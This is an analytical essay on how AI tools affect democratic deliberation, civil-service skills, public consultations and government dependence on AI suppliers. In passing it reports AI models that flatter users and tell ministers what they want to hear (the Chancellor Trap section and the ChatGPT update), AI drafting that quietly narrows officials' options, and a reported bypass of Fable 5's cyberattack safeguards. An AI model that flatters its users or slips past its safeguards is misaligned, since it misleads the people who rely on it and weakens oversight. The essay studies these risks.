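*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a working public website where agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins discussions when it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's statements. The platform has shown another problem. When somebody adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of each absent agent's ranking until that agent returns, so some of the positions it counts are always placeholders. Users can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that looks most likely to misrepresent them.

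By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words about technical safety governance. Longer notes on a user did not make the agent's opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 of its opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that when an agent's notes don't cover a topic, it falls back on what the underlying model tends to write. Agreement among a thousand delegates could then be mistaken for agreement among a thousand citizens when it mostly reflects one model.

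Models can also agree too readily when they talk to each other. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had models play the participants in a recorded group discussion of a reasoning task and found that the models reached agreement more often than the people had. The result may not carry over to political questions, but a ministry that used simulated citizens to learn whether a proposal was divisive would risk underestimating the disagreement.

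Delegates for organisations are harder to check than delegates for individuals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) extends the idea to political parties, whose members disagree among themselves. A person can say when her delegate gets her opinion wrong, but it is less clear who can do this for a party.

### Why a predicted opinion is not participation

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that even without these problems, a delegate that predicted its owner's vote perfectly could not replace voting. A voter decides for herself how to turn her preferences, with all her doubts and loyalties, into a single vote. A delegate does this for her in a way that neither she nor anyone else can easily inspect.

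People also often have no opinion for the delegate to predict. Many have never thought about whether an insurer should need a human reviewer, and would form a view only by talking about it. The delegate predicts what they would say today, whereas an assembly is meant to find out what they would say after ten days of evidence and argument.

Supporters fairly reply that few citizens participate now. A parliamentary committee that considers 300 clauses a year hears from lobbyists on most of them and from ordinary people on almost none, so a delegate that is right 75% of the time might be better than no input. I find this convincing for advice, such as a warning to the committee that a clause would anger tenants. I find it much less convincing for binding votes, where no one is there to notice an error.

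### Does faster deliberation still do its job?

People who favour deliberation expect it to change minds, teach participants something, and produce decisions that the losing side can accept. In 30% of rounds with the Habermas Machine, participants reported moving closer to the group's view, and in 60% they reported no change. The researchers asked immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. If an AI delegate deliberates on someone's behalf, she won't learn anything or change her mind unless she reads what it did.

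Only those who take part in a deliberation learn from it, as Tessler and colleagues also point out in their 2026 paper. They cite a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one, including on whether they had learned about people unlike themselves. Automated moderators save organisers money, so more people can take part, and each participant still spends as much time deliberating. *Agora* (2026) goes further by using interviews with real people to let users practise finding a proposal that others would support.

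Public acceptance of AI-assisted deliberation has been tested least. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are much less willing than others to accept deliberation that relies on AI. If those groups stay away, the process will be less representative, even if the software treats every participant fairly. Slow human deliberation has mixed results too. In their review of earlier research, Tessler and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies have led to both better and worse decisions, and have sometimes polarised people.

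Ireland shows what slow public deliberation can achieve. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens spent five weekends considering the country's near-total ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended a much more liberal law than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then studied the question for months, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

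Software like Consult could have sorted the thousands of public submissions to that assembly in an afternoon. But a statement produced by the 99 delegates that same evening probably would not have carried as much weight with the committee or the voters. The assembly's five weekends took about 1,000 person-days. The UK government hopes that Consult will save officials 75,000 days a year, so a small part of that time would be enough for several assemblies of the same size, if ministers chose to use it that way.

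## Does relying on these tools deepen the delegation to AI they are meant to counter?

An official who uses Consult reads the software's ranked list of themes instead of 50,000 replies, though she still decides what to recommend to ministers. Critics argue that many small arrangements like this could add up to the same loss of human influence that supporters want the tools to prevent.

### When reviewing AI takes more AI

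In Kulveit and colleagues' account of relative disempowerment, a state run largely by AI may work very well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, while citizens find it harder to understand or criticise what the government does.

A parliamentary committee can question a human official about a decision, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review properly, and that any review may depend on more AI. Someone would then have to check that AI too, and so on.

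The chain of delegation can stop if the checking tool produces something a person can verify. Suppose a regulator uses AI to review an insurer's automated refusals. If the tool picks out 40 refusal letters that contradict the customers' contracts, an inspector can read them and judge for herself. If it reports only that the insurer's system is fair, she has nothing to check, but a regulator in a hurry may still prefer that simpler answer.

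### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a ruler can lose power while keeping every legal right to it. Whoever selects, ranks and drafts the papers that reach the ruler can in practice shape the decisions, which the ruler merely signs. In a modern ministry, this work increasingly falls to the mediation layer, the systems that retrieve, rank, summarise and draft what a decision-maker sees before deciding.

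Niu takes the idea from three episodes in Chinese history. In one, from 207 BC, Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said "deer". After that, officials were too frightened to contradict him. Niu sees a milder version of this in how developers train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree with users, including users who are wrong. A minister who asks a model whether her favourite policy will work may therefore be told that it will, even if it won't.

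After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed military orders to reach commanders quickly, so they let palace eunuchs carry messages past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to choose which reports the emperor read first, which let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, a report of famine came too late if he read it after approving a military campaign. Niu compares the eunuchs to AI search tools, which show the user only the top-ranked documents. This case should worry anyone who wants faster institutions, because the emperors gave the eunuchs this power by trying to speed up their own.

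An AI draft puts a busy official in a position similar to that of the later Ming emperors. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could make every decision himself. Court records credit him with handling 3,391 separate matters in eight days in 1384, more than 400 a day. His successors relied on secretaries who attached a slip with a suggested reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, which he did in red ink, but to reject one he had to work out a better answer, so he usually approved.

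The risk of blame also pushes officials to defer to AI, as Niu points out. An official who overrides the AI and is wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system.

Niu chose these episodes because each illustrates one way of losing control, so they can't show how often rulers lose it. Some Chinese rulers also regained control. In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor greatly expanded a system in which officials around the country wrote to him privately, and he wrote comments on their letters himself. This let him check what his ministers told him against what other people saw.

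### What recorded AI incidents can show

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administrations deal with failures quietly, fewer AI failures should become public as governments put more services online. Niu measures online services with a UN index that runs from 0 to 1, and public failures with the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports and similar accounts of AI failures. Niu compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

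When a country's index rose by 0.1, the database was about 10 percentage points less likely to record any AI incident there the following year. Online services did not predict the number of incidents per person. Niu concludes that digital government may make it less likely that failures become public at all.

The estimate is very uncertain. With ten countries, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. A different version of the test gave a somewhat clearer result, but it used only six countries because it excludes those with an incident in every year or in none. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain only about 40 separate readings of it.

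A bigger problem is that the database covers AI incidents of every kind, including those at private companies. A government's online tax forms are unlikely to affect whether a newspaper reports a crash involving a self-driving car.

Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish a country that hides its failures from one that has fewer. Suppose one ministry makes 1,000 serious errors a year and 1% of them become public, while another makes 100 and 10% become public. Both have ten public errors, although the first makes ten times as many errors in total. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to recheck a random sample of each ministry's decisions, as researchers did with the default judgments in Los Angeles.

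Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal support Niu's argument better than the panel does. Both happened in highly digital governments, and the harm built up for years before ministers responded. But both eventually became public, so they don't show how many similar failures remain hidden.

### A chain that ends in permanent loss

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a government that relies on AI much more capable than today's. AI systems that rank information by how much attention it attracts push visible crises to the top, so institutions move staff and money from prevention to emergencies. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, much as an official at the US Transportation Department has reported that many people see humans as a "choke point". Institutions therefore delegate more decisions to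 AI. Their staff get less practice making decisions and eventually can't challenge the AI's. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values people held when the systems were built.

Sahoo turns part of this into a formula for an institution's capacity to question and change what the AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × D − α)

Here D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and δ is the yearly loss if it delegates all of them, which Sahoo sets at 8%. The extra loss α, set at 9%, applies only when staff don't use their skills at all. With these figures, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall too low to recover. With other plausible figures, Sahoo finds a range of 8 to 50 years.

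The formula leaves out learning, so capacity can only fall, or stay level if the institution delegates nothing. Under the formula, an institution that delegates half its decisions but keeps its staff practised loses 4% of its capacity a year. If it regained 4% a year through hiring and training, it would lose nothing. Every scenario ends in permanent loss mostly because the formula includes no way to recover, although Sahoo presents this uniform outcome as a sign that the result is robust.

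The figures are also doubtful. Sahoo's sources for how fast people lose complex skills include a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sahoo cites a 1989 book for the effects of privatising British prisons, although the first privately run prison there opened in 1992. A case study of the US budget puts prevention spending in 2007 at $150 billion, or 86% of federal spending, but $150 billion was about 5%.

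The causal chain is still worth testing, but its first step fits social media better than the tools institutions have adopted so far. Consult, for example, doesn't rank themes by how angry people are about them.

### Expertise, argument and human ties

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make the broadest version of the objection in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and argue that AI does this damage even when people use it as its designers intended.

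Their first reason is the loss of expertise. When the AI is right, the people who know the work get less practice and their employers value them less, and when it is wrong, someone has to spend time fixing its mistakes. Employees also pass on knowledge when one takes over a job from another, and this stops if an AI system takes over instead. A commentary in Social Europe explains that budgets make this worse, because when an office can produce the same work with fewer people, managers first cut the junior posts in which people learn judgment. Managers may not notice the loss because they measure output, which AI keeps up.

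Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI removes chances to object. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that she owes more money, and she can't contest the rule behind the decision without seeing it. They add that AI won't challenge an order as a person might, at the risk of a career. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But Petrov was working with an automated system and overruled it, so his case also supports their opponents.

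Finally, Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to weaken the ties that colleagues need to disagree productively. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that makes extra work for whoever gets it. About half thought less of the sender's creativity and ability, and 42% found the sender less trustworthy. This shows that people resent careless work, but it is little evidence about careful uses of AI. Groups that used the Habermas Machine, by contrast, became less divided.

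Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions were fragile and ineffective before AI, and they don't claim that removing AI would repair them. They argue mostly from what the design of AI encourages people to do and offer few measurements from inside courts or ministries. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, praises the paper's focus but expects that even readers unenthusiastic about AI may disagree with much of the paper.

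### Three steps that are easy to confuse

An official may use an AI tool and still make the choice herself. Or she may let the tool shape the choice, for example by accepting its draft without considering other options. Her office may also lose the ability to do the work without the tool. These can happen in sequence, but they don't have to. One office might accept too many AI drafts and still be able to write good ones itself, while another might check every draft carefully and gradually forget how to write one.

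Researchers have mostly studied these steps in separate experiments, and rarely among officials.

### Do people follow bad advice?

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students use a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. When it failed to give a warning, they noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. The simulator is now outdated, but more recent experiments have found similar effects among professionals.

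In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored about 73% on diagnosis, while the others scored about 85%. The model is out of date, but this matters less than usual because the researchers added the errors themselves. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which also gives people less reason to look for them.

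Officials may be more careful than this suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked 1,345 Dutch civil servants to make a hypothetical staffing decision, using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. Two similar experiments with about 1,500 other people also found no special trust in algorithms. But the civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which probably made them wary. And because the experiments compared trust in algorithms with trust in experts, people could still have trusted both too much.

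AI can also shape a choice without giving advice. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI writing assistant set to favour one side argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. The assistant used GPT-3, which is now a very old model, but the result is still relevant to ministries because an official who edits an AI-written draft may come to believe it.

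### Do people lose skills?

The most striking evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a rise in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall.

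Learners seem to be at greater risk because they may never acquire the skill. In a January 2026 study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. They weren't significantly faster either. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than those who let it write the code.

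A tool's design can greatly affect whether relying on it weakens people's skills. In a trial at a Turkish high school in 2023, students who practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did better during practice but scored 17% lower than other students once they no longer had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this harm. The model is old, but a legislature's drafting office faces the same design choice when it trains new lawyers.

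Social Europe praises aviation because pilots still fly by hand to stay in practice. In a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, hand-flying skills had mostly lasted, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and working out what to do next without the computer. Judgement may therefore need separate practice, and it is also the skill that ministries most need to keep.

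### Can workplaces cope without AI?

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how software developers coped when Italy's data protection authority suddenly made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks in 2023. In an early analysis of about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they found that Italian developers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, they found that experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

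This is weak evidence of dependence, because developers adjusted quickly. But they had been using ChatGPT for only a few months, and most had learned to program without it. A ban today, when AI writes most of the code at some companies, could be much more disruptive.

A 2025 survey suggests how dependence on AI might start. Among 319 people who used AI at work, those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Hartzog and Silbey cite this as early evidence that AI erodes skills. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and did not test whether they had become worse at their jobs.

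Most of these studies lasted between an hour and a few months. Nobody appears to have studied whether staff at a ministry, court or regulator can still do their jobs without AI after using it for several years.

### Officials have always relied on someone

Ministers have never written most of their own papers. They rely on civil servants, who rely on agencies, which rely on consultants and industry data. The Dutch experiments support this reply, because people gave an algorithm no more weight than they gave an expert. Administrative law has also long dealt with decisions that one person prepares and another signs.

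Delegating work to AI instead of civil servants removes some protections that people barely noticed they had. A minister can ask a civil servant why she left something out, and learn from her face as well as her answer. A civil servant can refuse an unlawful order, resign or tell a journalist. Ten civil servants are also likely to have different blind spots, unlike ten copies of the same model.

Banning official tools may also lead staff to use private ones. The intern whose ChatGPT research ended up in Judge Neals's order had broken the judge's policy by using it. In a UK survey published in 2024, 22% of 938 public service workers said they used generative AI, when few had an official tool. Some Italian developers also seem to have got around the ChatGPT block. If staff will use AI anyway, providing an approved tool at least lets a ministry record what they do with it. This is a good reason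 to provide one, but it doesn't settle whether the tool should draft policy options.

Slow institutions also lose power. If inspectors can read only 200 of an industry's 200,000 refused claims each year, a regulator that rejects AI keeps full judgement over those 200 but leaves the other 199,800 as the insurers' own AI decided them. This argument is stronger for monitoring than for drafting, because drafting is only one stage of making a rule.

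Kulveit and colleagues would still object that a faster state does not necessarily serve its citizens. The regulator's new capacity helps policyholders only as long as they can influence the regulator.

### A minister signs a brief

Suppose a minister has to decide whether insurers must have a person review every refused claim. Her officials have 400 documents, including consultation replies, company data and court rulings. They ask an AI system to find the important ones, summarise them, set out the options and recommend one. The minister reads the result for ten minutes and signs off on the recommendation.

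The system selects 20 documents and leaves out 380. Suppose eight of those 380 describe a problem nobody expected. An official who reads 30 of the 380 at random has just under an even chance of finding at least one of the eight. Someone who knows the subject could also notice that a particular group hasn't been heard from. The ministry can therefore regain control at this stage if someone spends a few hours checking what was left out.

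The summary is easier to check, because an official can compare it with the 20 documents in an afternoon.

The options are much harder to check. The draft offers the minister a voluntary code, human review of claims above 10,000, or no change. Each is reasonable and accurately described, but the draft omits review of every claim, which policyholders asked for. The official can't discover the omission by checking the draft against its sources, because nothing in it is false, and no later event will prove it wrong. Social Europe makes the same point about ministerial briefs, where the wording affects which policies seem politically possible.

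Control over the brief is most likely to pass to the AI when officials stop writing the list of options. The minister's signature matters less, because she never had time to reconstruct the evidence and always depended on someone else's list. An official drafting the options might have thought of reviewing every claim while writing them. Justice Sheehan made the same point about arbitrators writing their own decisions.

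The ministry can still recover from one bad brief. An opposition politician, a union or a policyholders' group may point out the missing option, and the minister can change her mind. But this takes months, and by then insurers may have laid off the people who know how to review claims.

The ministry finds it much harder to recover once its officials can no longer write the options themselves. Suppose 12 officials can write such a brief without AI and two of them leave each year. If their replacements only edit AI drafts, six of the original 12 remain after three years and none after six. The ministry could then hire people from a university, a union or another ministry that still trains people to do this work, but there may be nobody to hire if those places have also left the drafting to AI.

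### Which version of the objection survives

The evidence supports the claim that people, even experts, often accept bad advice from machines. That is a reason to check AI's work, but people also accept bad advice from one another. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claims that using AI inevitably destroys institutions, or that they have 15 to 20 years before the damage becomes permanent.

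Relying on these tools puts an institution in danger when it both lets AI set the options on questions that have no correct answer and cuts the work through which its staff learned to set them. An institution can recover from either choice alone, because staff who can write a brief themselves can notice a missing option, and an institution that still writes its own options keeps training people to do so. If it makes both choices, officials may stop noticing that the AI has narrowed their options, and the minister would have no reason to suspect it.

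On this view, the danger varies a lot between tools. People have something definite to verify when software checks references or flags suspicious refusals, but much less when it drafts policy options or selects which views a ministry hears. Budget pressure makes it likely that institutions will rely on tools that are hard to check while losing the skill to check them, because the junior posts where officials learn to judge are the easiest to cut.

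A ministry could gauge how much its officials depend on AI by asking them to write a few briefs each year without it and comparing these with their usual work. Social Europe calls a measure of the difference a "dependency index" and says that almost no institution records one.

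## Who gains the most speed, and who controls the tools?

A ministry whose officials keep all their skills can still fall behind. If AI lets it read consultation replies ten times as fast but brings in twenty times as many, reading them takes twice as long. Courts face a similar problem if the government writes rules faster than judges can review them. A regulator may be able to speed up only by relying on tools from a company it regulates.

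### When the public speeds up too

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They searched 12 countries for surges that officials or another reputable source had blamed on AI, and found 84. Submissions had become more complex in 90% of these surges and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, blame AI for most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters to these courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

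In nearly all the cases, people used chatbots to write text and then submitted it themselves. The collection can't show how common flooding is, because it includes only surges that someone had already blamed on AI, and some of them began before ChatGPT came out.

In England, residents can pay £45 for software called Objector, which takes minutes to find grounds for opposing a planning application, according to The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 emails about a housing scheme, including an error-filled 160-page critique of the developer's 35-page transport statement.

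Councils can probably keep up with the number of consultation replies. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the UK housing ministry, reports that a tool cut the analysis of one set of replies from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five other planning authorities then saved around 90% of their analysis time. At that rate, a council could analyse ten times as many replies in the same time as before.

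The 160-page critique is harder to deal with. A model can summarise it in seconds, but a planning officer still has to check its claims, because one might be right and a court can overturn a decision that ignored a relevant point. If the resident spent an hour producing the document and the officer needs two days to check it, faster sorting doesn't reduce that difference. Deborah Evans, who leads an association of council lawyers, told Peters that using AI to respond doesn't necessarily work, and that councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud.

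### Who sent the comments?

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had spent nearly two years on the proposal and estimated that it would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, a campaign sent more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing such messages, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency normally receives fewer than five comments on an item.

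When its staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written, only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about it. With so few replies, the share of unauthorised comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, and whether the campaign decided the vote, because nearly 40 local governments opposed the proposal and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

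If two board members had voted the other way, the proposal would have passed. A tool like Consult could have sorted those comments in about an hour, but it would have reported the same overwhelming opposition. An agency that counts replies as votes therefore needs to know who sent them. Mass letters have less effect on an agency that reads replies for their reasons, because 20,000 letters that make the same argument add only one argument.

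Chris Schmitz told Stokel-Walker that an obvious way to stop people from flooding institutions with messages is to let every citizen say one thing. People would have to prove who they are, and over 100 jurisdictions have some digital system for this. The limit would stop one resident from sending 500 emails but not from sending one email of 160 pages. Having to prove their identity could also discourage people who have reason to fear the government.

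Governments more often choose quicker measures. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, as they have in earlier surges, but also to reduce access. Suppose a ministry charges 30 to reply to a consultation on refused insurance claims. A policyholder with 30 at stake won't reply, while the insurer won't notice the fee. The fee would save officials time by keeping out the people the ministry most needs to hear from.

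### Lawsuits

Americans without a lawyer filed 41,490 federal lawsuits in 2025, compared with an average of about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Bad luck or hardship could have caused the increase, so *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, since prisoners generally have little access to chatbots. By 2025 the share of people representing themselves had risen 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier trend.

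The comparison rules out causes that affect prisoners and people outside prison equally, such as a change in how a court records its cases. But it can't rule out household debt and weaker consumer protection, the explanations Georgetown Law prefers, because they also affect people outside prison more. The researchers work for micro1, a company that tests legal AI.

Text analysis suggests a smaller role for AI. *The New Pro Se* found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of recent complaints in the groups of cases it examined, after subtracting false alarms. If that held for all 41,490 cases, AI would have helped write about 5,800 of them, less than a third of the 18,500 extra cases. The true share could be higher, since text analysis can miss people who edit AI text or use a chatbot only for advice.

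Companies can file faster too. Georgetown Law points to evidence that corporate creditors use AI to file debt claims in state courts, where many defendants never respond and lose by default. AI has not made it equally easy to handle those claims. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of a set of complex legal tasks. A model that can write a passable complaint may still be unable to do the work a judge must do on it.

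### AI as a lobbyist

Lobbyists can also use AI to change people's minds before a consultation or a vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion with 6,923 people, conducted for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

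AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, whom the researchers had paid to prepare, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI's effect on donations was more than three times that of canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

AI's advantage over human debaters in persuading people seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion depended on how many factual claims a message contained, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

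Most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. That is reassuring about long-term opinion but less so about an upcoming vote, since a lobby group only needs the change to last until then. The participants had also volunteered to chat with a stranger, while most people won't give a lobbyist 14 minutes. A legislator who has heard the insurers' case for years may be harder to move.

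By making persuasive messages cheaper to write, AI could help policyholders' groups as well as insurers. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and reaching people costs money. The insurer would probably keep much of its advantage even if both sides used the same model.

The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that institutions could defend themselves by limiting how many claims each side can make. A committee can give each side ten minutes to speak, and a regulator can accept no more than four pages from anyone. Nobody has tested whether this works for written evidence, but it costs almost nothing and treats a large company and a pensioner alike. The experiment also suggests that institutions would sometimes do better to slow the other side down than to speed themselves up.

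### When the executive outruns its checks

An executive branch can also gain power over the legislature and courts without any change in the law. Suppose agencies issue 100 disputed rules a year and the courts can review 50 of them. If AI doubles the agencies' output and the courts don't speed up, the number of rules that take effect each year without review triples, from 50 to 150.

The US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini fits this pattern unusually well. The department's general counsel told staff that "we're flooding the zone", according to notes quoted in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). Ascher also cites reports that the Department of Government Efficiency hoped to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations within months.

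Congress would struggle to stop such a flood of rules. It can overturn a new rule with a simple majority in each house, but the president can veto that, so overturning a sitting president's own rules usually takes two-thirds of both houses. Courts can act only if someone sues, and a rule normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

AI can also help people who challenge rules in court. Ascher urges advocates to search new rules for the errors in reasoning that lead courts to strike them down, and software is good at this. A challenger may need to find only one serious error, so an agency that issues many careless rules could lose a lot of them in court. It might still benefit if companies have changed their behaviour by the time it loses.

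So far this is mostly a plan, and the department has published no count of AI-drafted rules. US presidents acted faster than Congress long before AI. President Trump signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025, and nobody has shown that AI made much difference to the number.

The imbalance may be larger in some American states. Virginia's governor ordered every state agency to use Vulcan's software. Monique Priestley told McQue that legislators in Vermont and many other states have no office or paid staff. But legislators with no staff may have the most to gain from AI. State legislators already use it to transcribe hearings and follow hundreds of bills across committees they have no time to attend. In the US House, by contrast, the lawyers who draft bills can't use commercial AI tools that many agencies have.

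Evidence from less democratic countries is thin, but it suggests that drafting was rarely the obstacle. Hungary's governing party formally proposed a new constitution on 14 March 2011 and passed it 35 days later, on 18 April. One of the constitution's main drafters said he had written much of it on an iPad. The party had a two-thirds majority, so it had little need to persuade anyone else. The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, which plans to write laws with AI, already faces so few checks that it has little more power to gain.

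Some Chinese courts have used software that compares a judge's proposed ruling with similar past cases and alerts senior officials when the ruling differs too much from them. This may make sentences more consistent, but it also helps superiors supervise judges who were never very independent. The change happens inside the court, so a count of laws or rules would not include it.

The danger is probably greatest in countries whose legislatures and courts are effective but slow. There, the executive has something to gain by outrunning them, and an opposition party may not notice until a large backlog has built up.

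### What happened to Claude Fable 5

Governments that use AI to handle a flood of submissions usually have to buy it from an outside supplier. In England, for example, councils are due to try a Google-built tool for processing planning applications, according to RICS Land Journal.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which one law firm described as the most capable model then on the market. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using it or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

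The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Fable 5's full ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that it had seen no evidence of a general method for doing so. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

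The interruption probably did little damage to public institutions, because few could have built anything important on a model that was three days old. If the order had come two years later and covered every model from the company, a foreign ministry might have lost the software that sorted its post and drafted its replies, and neither the ministry nor its supplier would have had a say in the decision.

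Public bodies have lost access to suppliers' tools in other ways. In 2025, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself, but the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software. In February 2026, President Trump told US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A supplier with firm limits can protect citizens from their government, but the supplier then decides what the government may do.

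### How dependence could weaken regulation

Nobody appears to have documented a regulator going easy on an AI company for fear of losing the company's tools, but it is fairly clear how this could happen.

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the remark within days. Leaving then would mostly have inconvenienced private users. If tax offices and courts depended on the company's models, ministers would have to take such a remark far more seriously.

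*Pricing.* In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for a dollar per agency for a year, and Google charged less than 50 cents. Such offers help agencies try the tools, but prices can rise once staff rely on them. An agency has a financial reason to stay as long as

current supplier's yearly price ≤ rival's yearly price + switching cost / years of the new contract

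Suppose a rival supplier charges 3 million a year, and switching would cost the agency 4 million in testing, security approval and retraining. Over a two-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to 5 million a year before the agency would save money by switching.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that she worries about sudden model changes as well as outages and suppliers' leverage. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because it made the model flatter users too much. An official who asked ChatGPT for advice that week would have got different answers to the same questions.

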